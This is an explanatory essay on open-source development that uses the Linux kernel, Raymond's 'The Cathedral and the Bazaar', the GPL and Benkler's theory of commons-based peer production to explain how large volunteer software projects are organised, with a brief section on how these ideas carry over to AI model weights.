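# Open-source development and the Linux kernel: how open collaboration organises complex software, and what it implies for AI

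## What is open-source development, and why is Linux its standard case?

In open-source development, developers publish a program's source code under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share it. Linux is the best-known example. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, began it as a hobby in 1991. More than 3,000 people contributed to the October 2026 version, many as employees of competing companies, and anyone can download it for free.

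Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C. A computer cannot run that text directly, so another program, the compiler, translates it into machine instructions. Most people install only the compiled program, which runs without the source but is nearly unreadable to people and very hard to change. A seller who ships only the compiled program therefore keeps control over what it does.

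Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the core program of an operating system, which shares the processor, memory and devices among all other programs. When a browser and a music player both need the processor, the kernel gives each a turn. A mistake in the kernel can crash every program that runs on it.

Changes reach the kernel as patches. A patch lists the lines its author wants to remove and the lines that should replace them, with an explanation. The maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel accepts or rejects it. An accepted patch becomes a commit in the repository, which holds the code and its full history. Torvalds keeps the official version, called the mainline. Anyone who dislikes his decisions may copy the repository and develop it separately under other leadership, creating a fork. Linux-libre is a mild example of a fork. The mainline contains some firmware that is not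 free software, and, according to the GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System*, activists maintain a modified version of Linux that is entirely free software.

### From GNU to "open source"

Programmers shared code long before the practice had a name. According to the GNU Project, Richard Stallman joined a group at MIT in 1971 that used only freely shared software, but by the 1980s nearly all software had owners who forbade sharing. Stallman responded with his *Initial Announcement* (1983), in which he said he would write a complete replacement for the Unix operating system, call it GNU (for "GNU's Not Unix"), and let everyone have it.

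When Richard Stallman asked for volunteers to help write GNU, he recognised that part-time work by scattered people would be very hard to coordinate on most projects, because "the independently-written parts would not work together". GNU could avoid this problem because it imitated Unix, which already fixed how the parts had to fit. Someone could write a substitute for a single Unix utility alone, and if it worked with the rest of Unix, it would probably work with the rest of GNU. Linux also imitates Unix, so it had the same advantage where the kernel meets other programs. No outside standard settles how the parts inside the kernel fit together, so its developers have had to find another way to keep them compatible.

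By 1990 the GNU developers had found or written every major component of an operating system except a kernel. Torvalds, who was not part of their project, announced his kernel in an online newsgroup in August 1991 and made it free software in 1992. Combined with the GNU components, it made a complete operating system.

The name "open source" came later, from people who wanted to persuade businesses. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that Linux's loose, public way of working was a better way to make software. In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would release the source code of Navigator, one of the leading web browsers, and that code became the basis of today's Firefox, as ITWeb recounts. A small group met in California on 3 February to make use of the publicity. Christine Peterson, then executive director of the Foresight Institute,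 a technology nonprofit, had thought of the name "open source", and in *How I coined the term 'open source'* she credits the Linux programmer Todd Anderson with proposing it to the group. The name took up only about a tenth of the meeting's notes, according to the Foresight Institute's *1998*, but Netscape had adopted it by the end of the month.

In *The Origins of 'Open Source'*, Raymond openly describes the plan as a marketing campaign that would use spin and rebranding. In *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?*, the Open Source Initiative, which has looked after the term since 1998, likewise calls the name a marketing programme for an idea that was already 15 years old.

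### Two names for nearly the same programs

In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that "free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs, but he rejects the newer term, "open source". By "free" he means freedom, not price. He thinks users should be able to run, study and change a program, and to redistribute it with or without their changes. He considers a program that denies them this a social problem, however well it works. Supporters of open source mostly make the practical argument that letting people change and share code makes it more powerful and reliable.

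Stallman imagines how two people would respond to an excellent closed program. The pure open-source enthusiast is surprised and asks for a copy, while the free software activist turns it down and supports a project to replace it. This is an opponent's sketch of the open-source view, and plenty of people hold both views at once, but it shows where the two differ. A closed program that works better can undermine the case for open source if that case is based on results, but not if it is based on rights.

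Both sides require more than access to the code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten conditions. For example, a licence must allow modified versions, and it may not demand a royalty on sales or exclude any person, group or field of use, such as business or genetic research. A licence that lets everyone read the code but bars competitors from using it does not qualify.

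Occasionally software meets the open-source standard but not the free-software one, as Linux does on some devices. Some manufacturers build devices that check a cryptographic signature before they will run a kernel. The owner can read and change the kernel's source, but cannot usefully run the changed version on the device. Stallman therefore counts the kernels on many Android products as nonfree, although their source code is both free and open source.

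### Copyleft

Copyright law forbids people to copy or change a program without permission, so every open-source project needs a licence that grants it. Permissive licences, such as the BSD and MIT licences, require little more than keeping the authors' copyright notice in copies. A company may take such code, improve it and sell the improved version as a closed product.

Copyleft is a licence rule that prevents this: changed versions that someone passes on to others must carry the same freedoms. Stallman's project wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). The kernel uses its second version, of June 1991, and the text in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* shows how the rule works:

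- Anyone who distributes a program that contains or derives from GPL code must license the whole of it on the same terms, at no charge.
- Anyone who distributes compiled copies must also supply the matching source code, or, in most cases, a written offer to supply it at cost that stays valid for at least three years.
- Each recipient automatically gets the same rights from the original authors, and nobody along the way may add restrictions.

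The GPL gets its legal force from ordinary copyright. Nobody has to accept the licence, but nothing else gives permission to change or distribute the program, and anyone who breaks its terms loses that permission.

The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes what happens when a programmer wants to contribute an improvement that their employer would rather sell. Once the employer learns that it can legally distribute the improved version only as free software, it usually releases the work instead of throwing it away. The GNU Project wrote the licence and gives no count of such cases, so this is testimony more than evidence. It does say that one important program, the GNU C++ compiler, exists only because of copyleft.

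The rule applies only when someone distributes the software, so a company that alters Linux for its own servers and never distributes the result need not share its changes. The GNU Project has a stricter licence, the Affero GPL, for programs that run as public services, but the kernel does not use it. The GPL also does not cover programs that merely run on Linux. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel licensing rules* treat the system-call interface, through which other programs ask the kernel for services, as a clear boundary, so a firm can sell a closed database for Linux without publishing its source code. The kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GPL only. It did not adopt version 3, which prohibits the locked devices that Stallman objects to.

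### How large Linux has become

A new version of the kernel appears roughly every nine or ten weeks. The table shows how many people contributed at least one change to each of five versions. The two oldest figures come from Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics*. The next two come from Corbet (2019), *5.3 Kernel development cycle statistics*, and Corbet (2026), *Development statistics for 6.19*. Jonathan Corbet has counted kernel contributions for many years at the news site LWN. The latest figure comes from Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*.

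| Version | Released | Developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.11 | March 2005 | 389 | Linux Magazine |
| 2.6.30 | June 2009 | 1,150 | Linux Magazine |
| 5.3 | September 2019 | 1,846 | Corbet |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 2,141 | Corbet |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 3,021 | Vaughan-Nichols |

In the last step, the count rose by 880 in eight months, almost as much as in the nearly seventeen years before that. AI tools played a large part in this increase. Version 7.3 had 807 first-time contributors, compared with 333 for version 6.19.

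Many newcomers do not stay. Corbet followed the 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022. About 36% never appeared in a second release, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025. The group that sustains the project from year to year is much smaller than the table suggests.

The kernel's source code has passed 41 million lines. Phoronix, a news site that covers Linux, counted 41,605,120 on 1 November 2026, just before 7.4-rc1, the first test version of the next release. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a breakdown of 31.4 million lines of code, 5.0 million of comments and 5.2 million blank. Totals depend on the counting tool. The blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, counted between 42.6 and 43.2 million for a version two releases older. The total also overstates the kernel's complexity,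 since much of the code describes particular pieces of hardware. About a third of what went into 7.4-rc1 was definitions for AMD graphics chips, according to Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, and Torvalds advised people to ignore them.

Linux runs on Android phones, desktop computers and storage servers, and on the machines that host virtual machines and containers in data centres.

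Writers on open source keep returning to the kernel partly because it is large and partly because its developers work in public. Each commit carries its author's name and usually the names of the people who reviewed and accepted it, so outsiders can check a theory about the project against the record. Theories of open source, especially Raymond's, also developed around Linux. But Linux is not typical. Few open-source projects have thousands of contributors or large companies paying for the work, and a method that suits the kernel may fail in a project run by two volunteers.

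### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call a good nonrival when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Software is nonrival because another copy costs almost nothing. A public good, such as street lighting, is nonrival and also open to everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it. The owner of a closed program can turn away people who do not pay. An owner who chooses an open-source licence gives up that power, which makes the program a public good.

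Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means using the good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a repair to the kernel would cost $50,000 in engineering time and be worth $10,000 to each of 100 companies, or $1 million in total. A company that paid for the repair alone would lose $40,000, so each does best to wait for another to act, and if they all wait, nobody writes it. Copyleft does not solve this problem, because it stops companies from distributing closed versions of the shared code but does not oblige anyone to contribute.

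Corbet could identify 227 employers whose staff contributed to version 6.19 of the kernel. Intel and AMD, which compete in the processor market, were among the most active. The kernel does not seem to have the shortage of labour that the reasoning above would lead us to expect.

### The parts of an AI model

People now call some AI models "open source" too, but a model has more pieces than a program does. Its developers start with training data, which for a language model is mostly text. Training code runs that data through the model repeatedly and adjusts the weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine the model's behaviour. Other software then loads the finished weights and runs the model. A company can publish any of these pieces and keep the rest private. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whether or not its training data and training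 code are available. Weights are a little like a compiled program, because nobody can learn how the model works just by reading them. But people can change a model's behaviour by training its weights further, without seeing the original data. The GPL defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and it is not obvious which piece of a model that would be.

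The first question is how work on the kernel is organised so that thousands of people, many of them from rival firms, keep adding to a single program without breaking it, even though most of them could take it for free and contribute nothing. The second is how much of that arrangement carries over to AI, where the tools are ordinary code but the weights are not.

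## What does "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" claim?

Eric Raymond had been working on Unix and free software for ten years when he came across Linux in early 1993. Linux contradicted his belief that a program as large as an operating system needed a small group of experts who worked apart from everyone else and released nothing until it was ready. Torvalds released new versions constantly (in 1991, sometimes more than one a day), delegated whatever he could and took contributions from almost anyone. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) called the experts' way of working the cathedral and Torvalds's way the bazaar. He argued that the bazaar makes better software, even when the program is very large, mainly because its contributors find and fix mistakes faster.

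Raymond puts most commercial development among the cathedrals, along with some free software. His main example is GNU Emacs, Stallman's text editor. A small group maintained its core and rarely released new versions. Meanwhile, Emacs users wrote a large library of add-ons, published them in archives that Stallman's Free Software Foundation did not control, and often rewrote them three or four times. So a program with an open licence can still be a cathedral, or part cathedral and part bazaar. In an early version of the essay, Raymond blamed some of this on the foundation's requirement of a copyright assignment for every contribution of more than twenty lines, which made it harder to accept help from strangers.

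### The fetchmail trial

Raymond tried the bazaar style on a small program of his own. In 1996 he wanted the email on his internet provider's machine to arrive on his home computer, which was online only part of the time. Programs for this existed, but replies to the mail they fetched went to addresses that did not exist. He sent improvements to Carl Harris, who had written one of these programs. Harris had lost interest in it and handed it over to Raymond.

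Raymond then copied Torvalds's habits. He released a new version at least every ten days or so, and daily in busy periods. He added everyone who wrote to him about the program to a list of testers, sent them chatty announcements and asked their opinion of design decisions. The testers sent good bug reports, often with a fix attached. One user, Harry Hochheiser, sent rough code that passed fetched mail to the computer's ordinary mail system. Raymond realised that this made nearly all of the program's other delivery options unnecessary, removed them, and renamed the program fetchmail. By 2000 about 800 people had contributed to it.

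The essay has 19 numbered lessons, and three are central to its argument. Good software starts with a developer's own need, because someone who needs a program cares whether it works. Developers should treat users as co-developers, because a user who can read the source code can point to the faulty line instead of only describing what appeared on the screen. Developers should also release early and often, so that testers don't hunt for bugs that someone has already fixed and soon see their own suggestions in use.

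Fetchmail is weak evidence for these claims. Raymond ran the trial himself, on a program far simpler than a kernel, and nobody developed the same program as a cathedral for comparison. He concedes that another project, EGCS, may be a better test. In August 1997 a group of programmers who thought that GCC, the GNU compiler, was stagnating started EGCS as a second version and deliberately ran it as a bazaar. GCC kept its closed group and infrequent releases. Within months EGCS had more features, and in April 1999 the Free Software Foundation dissolved the old GCC group and gave the EGCS team control. Both projects started with the same code and had the same pool of volunteers, which is rare in such comparisons. But the founders of EGCS were presumably among the people keenest to improve the compiler, and they might have overtaken GCC under any method that let them make their changes.

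### Linus's Law

Raymond explains the success of these methods with a rule that he worded himself but named Linus's Law, after Torvalds. The famous version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In the more careful formal version, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone" if there are enough co-developers and beta testers (people who try out unfinished versions). This version allows for exceptions. It also requires people who test and work on the program, so thousands of users who never look at the code or report a fault are not enough.

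Raymond first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and added that finding it is harder.

Raymond added his detailed account of the mechanism only in September 2000. One mistake in how a program handles memory might crash one computer and corrupt a file on another. A programmer can trace those symptoms back to the mistake by several routes, some much longer than others. An expert working alone tries them one at a time and may start with a long one, but if a hundred people search at once, someone will probably take a short route.

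As an invented example, if each of 500 testers has an independent 1% chance of tracing a bug, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If the bug appears only in conditions that hardly any user creates, each tester's chance might be one in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeds falls to about 0.5%. Adding testers also helps much less when they all use the program in the same way, because their chances of success are not independent.

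Raymond also argues that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That does not follow, because Linux might have survived thanks to the sound design it copied from Unix, or to Torvalds's skill at choosing patches. A program can also run for years with serious bugs that nobody has found.

### Brooks's Law and Raymond's reply

Brooks's Law gave many programmers a reason to think the bazaar could not work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. His reasoning was about how many pairs of people might need to communicate. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs, fifty make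 1,225, and the 3,021 developers who contributed to version 7.3 of the kernel make 4,561,710.

The hours people can work rise in proportion to their number, but the hours they spend talking rise with the number of pairs, so talking eventually takes up all their time. Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and each pair talks for half an hour of that, which uses one hour of working time between them. Ten people have 400 hours and spend 45 of them talking. Forty people have 1,600 and spend 780. A forty-first person adds no time for other work, and 81 people spend all of their 3,240 hours talking.

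Raymond replies that Brooks assumed everyone has to talk to everyone else, whereas a tester who finds a bug only has to tell whoever coordinates the project, not the other testers. He says "Debugging is parallelizable", a phrase he credits to a reader, Jeff Dutky, meaning that many people can debug at once without waiting for one another. He describes an open-source project as having a small core, typically one to three developers, and a "halo" of testers and occasional contributors that often numbers in the hundreds. Only the core has the full communication overhead that Brooks described. With a single coordinator, 3,021 people need 3,020 lines of communication instead of 4.56 million.

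This answer works well for finding bugs, but it covers much less of the other work. Two people redesigning interdependent parts of a program must agree on how the parts will fit together, however many testers they have. Raymond thinks volunteers can also explore designs in parallel, as Hochheiser did, but Raymond still had to decide to rebuild fetchmail around Hochheiser's idea, and that decision affected the whole program. Someone also has to review each patch, because a fix in one place can break something its author never looked at.

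The coordinator's time is also limited. If 3,020 people each send one message that takes five minutes to read, the coordinator needs about 252 hours, more than six working weeks, to read them all before answering any. The kernel spreads this load over a chain of maintainers, which fetchmail was too small to need. Raymond claims only that a large group with easy communication can outweigh the effects of Brooks's Law, not that he has abolished it.

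### What a bazaar needs first

Raymond admits that a bazaar cannot start from nothing, because volunteers need a program they can run and test. It may be crude and buggy, but it has to work well enough to persuade them that it could become good. Torvalds took his design from Unix and at first reused code and ideas from Minix, a small teaching system. Raymond started from Harris's program.

Netscape's browser shows what can happen when a project ignores this condition. For more than a year after the company released the source code, nobody could build the browser from it without a licence for Motif, a commercial software library. The project, by then called Mozilla, took two and a half years to ship a browser fit for everyday use, and it attracted far less outside help than its founders had hoped.

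Raymond thinks a bazaar project also depends on its leader, who need not be a brilliant designer but must recognise a good design when someone else offers it. The leader must also be good with people, since volunteers who feel ignored or bullied can leave. The bazaar is therefore less of a free-for-all than its name suggests, because so much depends on one person's judgement.

### Reputation and ownership

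Nobody can order volunteers to stay on a project. Raymond suggests that they stay for their own satisfaction and for a good name among other programmers, which he calls "egoboo", a word borrowed from science-fiction fans. He developed this into a fuller theory in *Homesteading the Noosphere* (Raymond, 1998). Open-source licences let anyone fork a project, yet programmers behave as if projects had owners. They rarely fork one, and those who do usually justify themselves at length in public.

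Raymond uses "owner" to mean the person whom other programmers accept as entitled to publish the official modified versions. Someone can become the owner by starting a project, taking it over from the previous owner (as Raymond did from Harris), or adopting an abandoned project after announcing the plan and waiting for objections. He compares these customs to John Locke's theory of land, in which people gain a claim to unowned land by working it.

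On this theory, owners are protecting credit. Open-source programmers belong to what Raymond calls a gift culture, where people gain standing through what they give away. A fork splits that standing between rival versions. Removing a contributor's name from the project's history is worse, because it takes away the only reward that person received.

Raymond based his theory of prestige on twenty years of watching projects, but at least one survey fits it poorly. Krishnamurthy, in *Cave or Community?* (2002), cites a survey by the Boston Consulting Group and MIT that asked contributors about their motives. The top five were intellectual stimulation, better skills, the chance to work with open-source code, a need for what the program does outside work, and a need for it at work. Reputation was not among them. People may not like to admit that they want admiration, but the survey supports Raymond's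 lesson about a developer's own need better than it supports his theory of prestige.

### How real projects compare

In 1999 Nikolai Bezroukov, a teacher who had edited a software bulletin, attacked Raymond's account in the online journal First Monday as far too simple. He thought open-source development was more like academic research, with the same inflated egos and burnt-out leaders, and he argued that a large project under time pressure has to become authoritarian.

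In *A Response to Nikolai Bezroukov*, Raymond (1999) accused Bezroukov of attacking a straw man. Bezroukov had compared Raymond's theory to vulgar Marxism, although Raymond had likened open source to a free market. He had also portrayed Raymond as believing that open-source programmers are ideally cooperative, although *Homesteading the Noosphere* discusses how they settle their conflicts. Raymond is right about both points, but he dismissed most of the rest of Bezroukov's paper as unrelated to his work, and so did not answer the argument about authority.

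In a second paper, Bezroukov argued that projects seem to escape Brooks's Law only when they already have a working prototype and have settled most of their design, as Linux could by copying Unix. Raymond comes close to conceding this in the conditions he sets. Bezroukov also pointed out that Torvalds has the final say over every change to the kernel, which looks more like a cathedral. The bazaar metaphor does obscure this control, because nobody in a bazaar decides which stalls may open.

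Krishnamurthy instead counted the developers on the 100 most active of the 480 projects listed as "mature" in spring 2002 on SourceForge, a large website for open-source programs. The median project had 4 developers, and the most common number was 1. The largest had 42, and only 19 projects had more than 10. He did not claim that this held for open source in general, but Healy and Schussman's *The Ecology of Open-Source Software Development* found a similar pattern in a very large sample, where only a tiny number of projects had strong collaboration.

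The small teams fit Raymond's account, since he expects a core of one to three developers. His account also requires a halo of contributors around that core, which an open licence allows but does nothing to attract. Many of these projects do not seem to have had such a halo. A third of Krishnamurthy's 100 projects had no messages in an official forum. Just as many had no forum, so some of the discussion may have taken place on mailing lists, but ten projects had neither a forum nor a mailing list.

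Apache, then the most widely used web server, did have a halo of contributors around its core developers. In *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (2000), Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb used about three years of the project's records to work out who had done what. Fielding was one of Apache's core developers. They found that 388 people contributed code, but the top 15 made 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the added lines. Repairs came from a wider group: 182 people made 695 changes in response to problem reports, and the top 15 made only 66% of these. About 3,060 people sent in problem reports, and only three of the 15 who sent the most were core developers.

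The same records show how much work goes into sorting problem reports, which Raymond's reply to Brooks leaves out. Only 591 of the 3,975 reports, about 15%, led to a change. Few developers monitored the database of reports, and the project relied on one or two volunteers to sort through it. Even with all this testing, Apache had more faults after release than four commercial products. Users reported 2.64 faults that led to a change for every thousand lines added, compared with 0.1 to 0.7 for the commercial products. Apache did have fewer faults per thousand lines added than commercial code that had not yet gone through its final round of testing.

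Mockus and colleagues suggested that the core of an open-source project will not grow beyond 10 to 15 people, because each member has to know in detail what the others are doing. Fifteen people make 105 pairs, which is still manageable. A project with too much work for a group that size would have to divide its code among several groups, each with strict ownership of its own part. Mockus and colleagues later tested and refined several of their hypotheses on Mozilla in *Two case studies of open source software development* (2002).

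Some of Raymond's claims are about testing: Linus's Law, the value of users as co-developers, and the benefit of frequent releases. A closed company could follow part of this advice by sending early versions to thousands of customers, though the customers could not point to the faulty line of code. His other claims are about organisation: a leader can run a large project without giving orders, reputation keeps volunteers at work, and many heads are better than one. Apache fits the claims about testing fairly well, since thousands of people reported problems without needing to coordinate. It gives less support to the claims about organisation, because a team small enough to vote on changes wrote most of the program. Fetchmail had a single leader and Apache a core of 15, so neither shows how 3,021 people can change the same program.

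## How does Benkler explain production without bosses or prices?

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. Someone who wants to make shoes could buy every hour of work and every piece of leather separately on the market, without a manager. Coase answered that using the market has its own costs, because buyers and sellers have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce the agreement. Economists call these transaction costs. An employer avoids many of them by hiring people once and then telling them what to do. But managing people also costs money, and more so as a firm gets bigger, so a firm stops growing when it would be cheaper to leave the next task to someone outside it.

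Suppose a company needs 40 small software repairs a year, and contracting an outside programmer for each one costs $300 in negotiation and checking, or $12,000 in total, on top of the repairs themselves. If supervising an employee who does the same work costs $8,000, the company should hire one. If it needs only ten repairs, negotiating and checking the contracts costs $3,000, and buying the repairs is probably cheaper.

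Free software fits neither arrangement well. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Yochai Benkler (2002) pointed out that its programmers did not generally choose their tasks because a boss gave an order or a customer offered a price, though some did. Benkler, then a law professor at New York University, called this commons-based peer production, meaning large-scale joint work that is not directed by prices or managers and whose product nobody owns exclusively. Raymond had explained Linux largely through the customs of programmers. Benkler wanted an explanation that also covered volunteers who write encyclopedias or proofread old books, and he looked for it in Coase's comparison of costs.

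### A third row in the table

Benkler combined Coase's theory with one by the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that people create property rights in a resource when the gain in efficiency is worth more than the cost of setting up and enforcing the rights. Together the two theories give a table with rows for markets and firms, and Benkler added a third row for peer production.

| Cheapest way to organise the work | Property rights are worth their cost | Property rights cost more than they are worth |
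|---|---|---|
| Market exchange | Markets (farmers' markets) | Commons (ideas and facts; roads) |
| Management | Firms (cars; shoes) | Common property regimes (Swiss pastures) |
| Peer production | Proprietary "open source" efforts (Xerox's Eureka) | Peer production processes (NASA Clickworkers) |

A common property regime is a resource shared by a defined group, whereas a full commons is open to everyone. Eureka, a system for Xerox's photocopier technicians, was closed to outsiders. When the manual did not solve a problem, a technician posted a question, colleagues suggested fixes, and experienced technicians reviewed them. Xerox paid nothing for the answers, but the technicians who wrote them got credit by name. For Clickworkers, NASA asked the public to mark craters on maps of Mars. Linux belongs in the same cell as Clickworkers, although its licence uses copyright, a property right, to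 keep the code common.

Benkler's argument rests on two advantages he thought peer production had over markets and firms: an information gain and an allocation gain. The table only classifies the options and gives no reason to think that peer production is ever the cheapest. The claim that people will use it when it is cheapest is close to true by definition.

### The information gain

When someone could do several jobs, a market guides the choice through prices, while in a firm a manager chooses. Either way, somebody first has to describe the work and the worker well enough to write a contract or give an order, and such descriptions leave out much of what matters about a person. Benkler calls prices and orders "lossy" because they lose this information. He gives the example of law firms, which pay their new lawyers very similar salaries although the graduates differ widely in ability and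 motivation.

A programmer whose laptop will not wake from sleep might have once written code for the chip responsible, be annoyed enough to look into the problem, and have a free Saturday. She knows all of this, but a manager at another company does not, and no job advertisement would list it. In peer production, the programmer can give herself the task.

People also give themselves tasks they are bad at. Benkler accepts this, and says that practically every successful project therefore has some way to filter contributions, such as review by other contributors or averaging many answers to the same question. He expects the problem to be worse for tasks that need a rare skill, like programming, than for tasks almost anyone can do, like rating a comment on a website. The information gain therefore comes with extra filtering work, and software is one of the fields that needs the most, as Apache's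 many fruitless problem reports suggest.

### The allocation gain

Even if everyone knew who was best at a job, that person might work for the wrong company. Suppose a programmer at one firm could add $20,000 more value to another firm's product than any of its own employees could, but the negotiation and legal work needed to give her access to the code would cost $30,000. The firms won't make the deal, and a less suitable person will do the job. If the code is open, she can start without asking either firm.

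Benkler illustrates the effect with two people and two resources, such as two pieces of code. If each person works at a separate firm with one of the resources, there are two possible uses. If the firms pool everything, each person alone can use the first resource, the second, or both, which makes six uses. The two people can also collaborate on the first, the second, or both, which brings the total to nine.

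His figures fit the formula (2^a − 1)(2^r − 1), which counts the ways any group of at least one of *a* people can work on any set of at least one of *r* resources. Ten people and ten resources give 1,046,529 combinations. If two firms split the people and resources equally, each firm has 31 × 31 = 961 combinations, for a total of only 1,922.

Benkler doubted that his example could support a formula like Metcalfe's Law, which says that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of users. He claimed only that the gains from pooling grow more than proportionally. His caution was wise, because nearly all of the million combinations are worthless. For example, nobody benefits when a graphics specialist and an expert on file storage rewrite the code for a printer together. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a very good match, but somebody still has to find it. A bigger pool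 also contains more pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, which is the problem that worried Brooks.

The gain also depends on software being nonrival, so Benkler made no claim about ordinary physical goods.

Benkler also acknowledges that a larger pool contains more incompetent or malicious people, and that wages may work better for standardised work that needs steady effort more than unusual talent. Contributors will also duplicate one another's work. He replies that much of the duplicated effort would otherwise have gone into watching television, and that several attempts at one problem give a project more to choose from. The point about television applies better to amateurs who mark craters than to professional programmers, who could have spent the time on other useful code.

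### Why people would take part

Benkler describes people's motives with the formula R = M + H + SP. R is a person's total reward for doing something, M is money, H is the pleasure of the activity itself, and SP is the social and psychological reward, such as respect or a sense of belonging. Extra money matters less to people who already have enough. Money can also reduce or increase SP. A dinner guest who offers to pay the host for the meal will probably not be invited again, while a professional athlete's salary adds to the athlete's standing.

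So pay can sometimes make people less willing to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer values the pleasure of fixing a bug one evening at 20 and the thanks of other users at 50. A payment worth 10 to her might make the work feel like a badly paid job and cut the value of the thanks to 25. Her total reward, including the payment, would fall from 70 to 55. Nobody has measured these quantities for kernel developers, and the formula is mostly useful for showing that payment can reduce the value of other rewards.

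Volunteers may also care whether others profit from their work. Benkler suggests that volunteers who moderated discussions at AOL, an internet company, may have left because they realised their work was making the company more valuable. Free software seemed surprisingly unaffected by this. People kept contributing even after the founders of Red Hat, which sells services for Linux, briefly became billionaires following its 1999 flotation. Benkler also doubts that reputation, the explanation Raymond favours, explains very much, because neither Apache nor the Free Software Foundation credited individuals for the code it approved.

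Payment is less practical for small contributions. If a two-line correction is worth $40 to its users and a contract for it would cost $100 to arrange, no one will buy it. But if someone enjoys writing the correction and a project can accept it with a few dollars' worth of effort, the project gets something that neither a market nor a firm would have paid for.

People are also easier to motivate when each contribution is small. A job of 10,000 hours takes 500 hours each from 20 people, but only half an hour each from 20,000. Benkler argues that with enough contributors, a project needs only a trivial amount of direct payment.

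Benkler answers the free-riding problem by arguing that a project needs enough of its users to contribute, but not most of them. The rest do no harm because their copies take nothing away from anyone. They may even help contributors who want a reputation or sell services to users. It would do harm if someone took the joint product and shut the contributors out, but the GPL prevents this. The argument also assumes that the work can be split up. If a $50,000 repair to the kernel needs one expert for several months, thousands of people with half an hour to spare cannot replace that expert.

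### Three conditions and cheap computers

Benkler concludes that a project's total size does not limit peer production. What matters is how well the work divides and how cheaply people can put it back together, and he sets three conditions:

- **Modularity:** the product must divide into parts that people can make independently and at different times.
- **Granularity:** most of the parts must be small, because few people will do a large one for little reward. It helps if some are bigger, so that keen contributors can take on more.
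- **Integration:** checking the contributions and combining them into one working product must be cheap.

Clickworkers met all three easily. One software engineer ran it part-time, with occasional help from two scientists. In its first six months, more than 85,000 people visited the site and made 1.9 million entries, many of them repeat markings of the same craters. People who came only once had done 37% of the work, according to an early study. Software averaged the repeat markings, which removed mistakes and deliberate nonsense. NASA found the result almost indistinguishable from the work of an experienced geologist.

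Integration is harder when software cannot do it alone. Besides averaging, Benkler describes integrating contributions through peer review, shared norms, and review by a hierarchy. He warns against rewarding integrators with ownership of the result, since contributors may then feel they are working for someone else's profit and stop contributing.

Production without bosses or prices also depends on volunteers owning the equipment they need. For more than 150 years, publishing and broadcasting required printing presses, film studios or transmitters, which only organisations with a lot of money could afford. Once personal computers were cheap and connected by the internet, the main scarce input was human creativity. The people who had it already owned the machines, so they no longer needed an investor.

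Benkler (2017), in *Peer Production, the Commons, and the Future of the Firm*, kept the condition that equipment must either cost little or already be in the hands of many potential contributors. This condition can hold for one stage of production and fail for another. Only a few companies can afford a factory for advanced computer chips, but others design chips and send the designs to those factories. Training a large AI model may be another stage that needs too much equipment to meet the condition.

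Papadimitropoulos (2018), in *Commons-Based Peer Production in the Work of Yochai Benkler*, finds it paradoxical that Benkler confines peer production to digital goods yet imagines the commons controlling the world economy. That criticism does not fit Benkler's 2002 article, where he says explicitly that peer production will not necessarily replace firms or markets.

### An encyclopedia, a novel and a kernel

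Wikipedia was a good early test of Benkler's theory. When he wrote about it in 2002, it was about 18 months old and roughly 2,000 volunteers had written about 30,000 articles. In an informal comparison, he judged it neither systematically better nor worse than the online Columbia Encyclopedia. An encyclopedia suits his conditions well. People can write the article on chimpanzees without waiting for the one on copyright, and a contribution can be a corrected spelling or a whole article. Any reader can remove a bad edit, and a shared norm of neutrality helps them agree on which edits are bad. Wikipedia's later growth into a major reference work is strong evidence for the theory, because its success was far from certain in 2002.

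Benkler expected novels to resist peer production. The last chapter of a novel depends on what happened in all the others, and readers expect one voice throughout, so dividing the work into small pieces tends to spoil it. The most successful attempt he knew of was a website called The Company Therapist, where people contributed patients' interview notes or the therapist's comments. It worked because its founders used a mosaic of characters and stories instead of a conventional plot, so it didn't need a single author.

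The kernel falls somewhere between the two. Its contributions range from a one-line correction to code for a whole family of graphics chips, and people can write many of them on an ordinary computer. The code for devices is quite modular, because code for one device often has little to do with code for another. The code that manages memory is less modular, because every running program depends on it and a change there can have effects almost anywhere.

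The kernel differs most from the projects that best fit Benkler's theory in how it integrates contributions. Maintainers cannot average two patches as NASA averaged two crater markings. They also cannot let anyone edit the official version and wait for readers to notice mistakes. One bad line may crash a machine or let an intruder in, so somebody competent has to judge each patch before accepting it.

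### Managers, maintainers and hierarchy

For this reason Benkler classed the kernel's method of integration as "hierarchically managed review". The legal scholar David McGowan had already used Coase to explain Linux in *Legal Implications of Open-Source Software* (2001), but reached a quite different conclusion. According to Benkler, McGowan assumed that a project outside the market needs hierarchical control to coordinate it, and showed that kernel development has such control. If so, Linux might be just an unusual firm, and the table would not need its third row.

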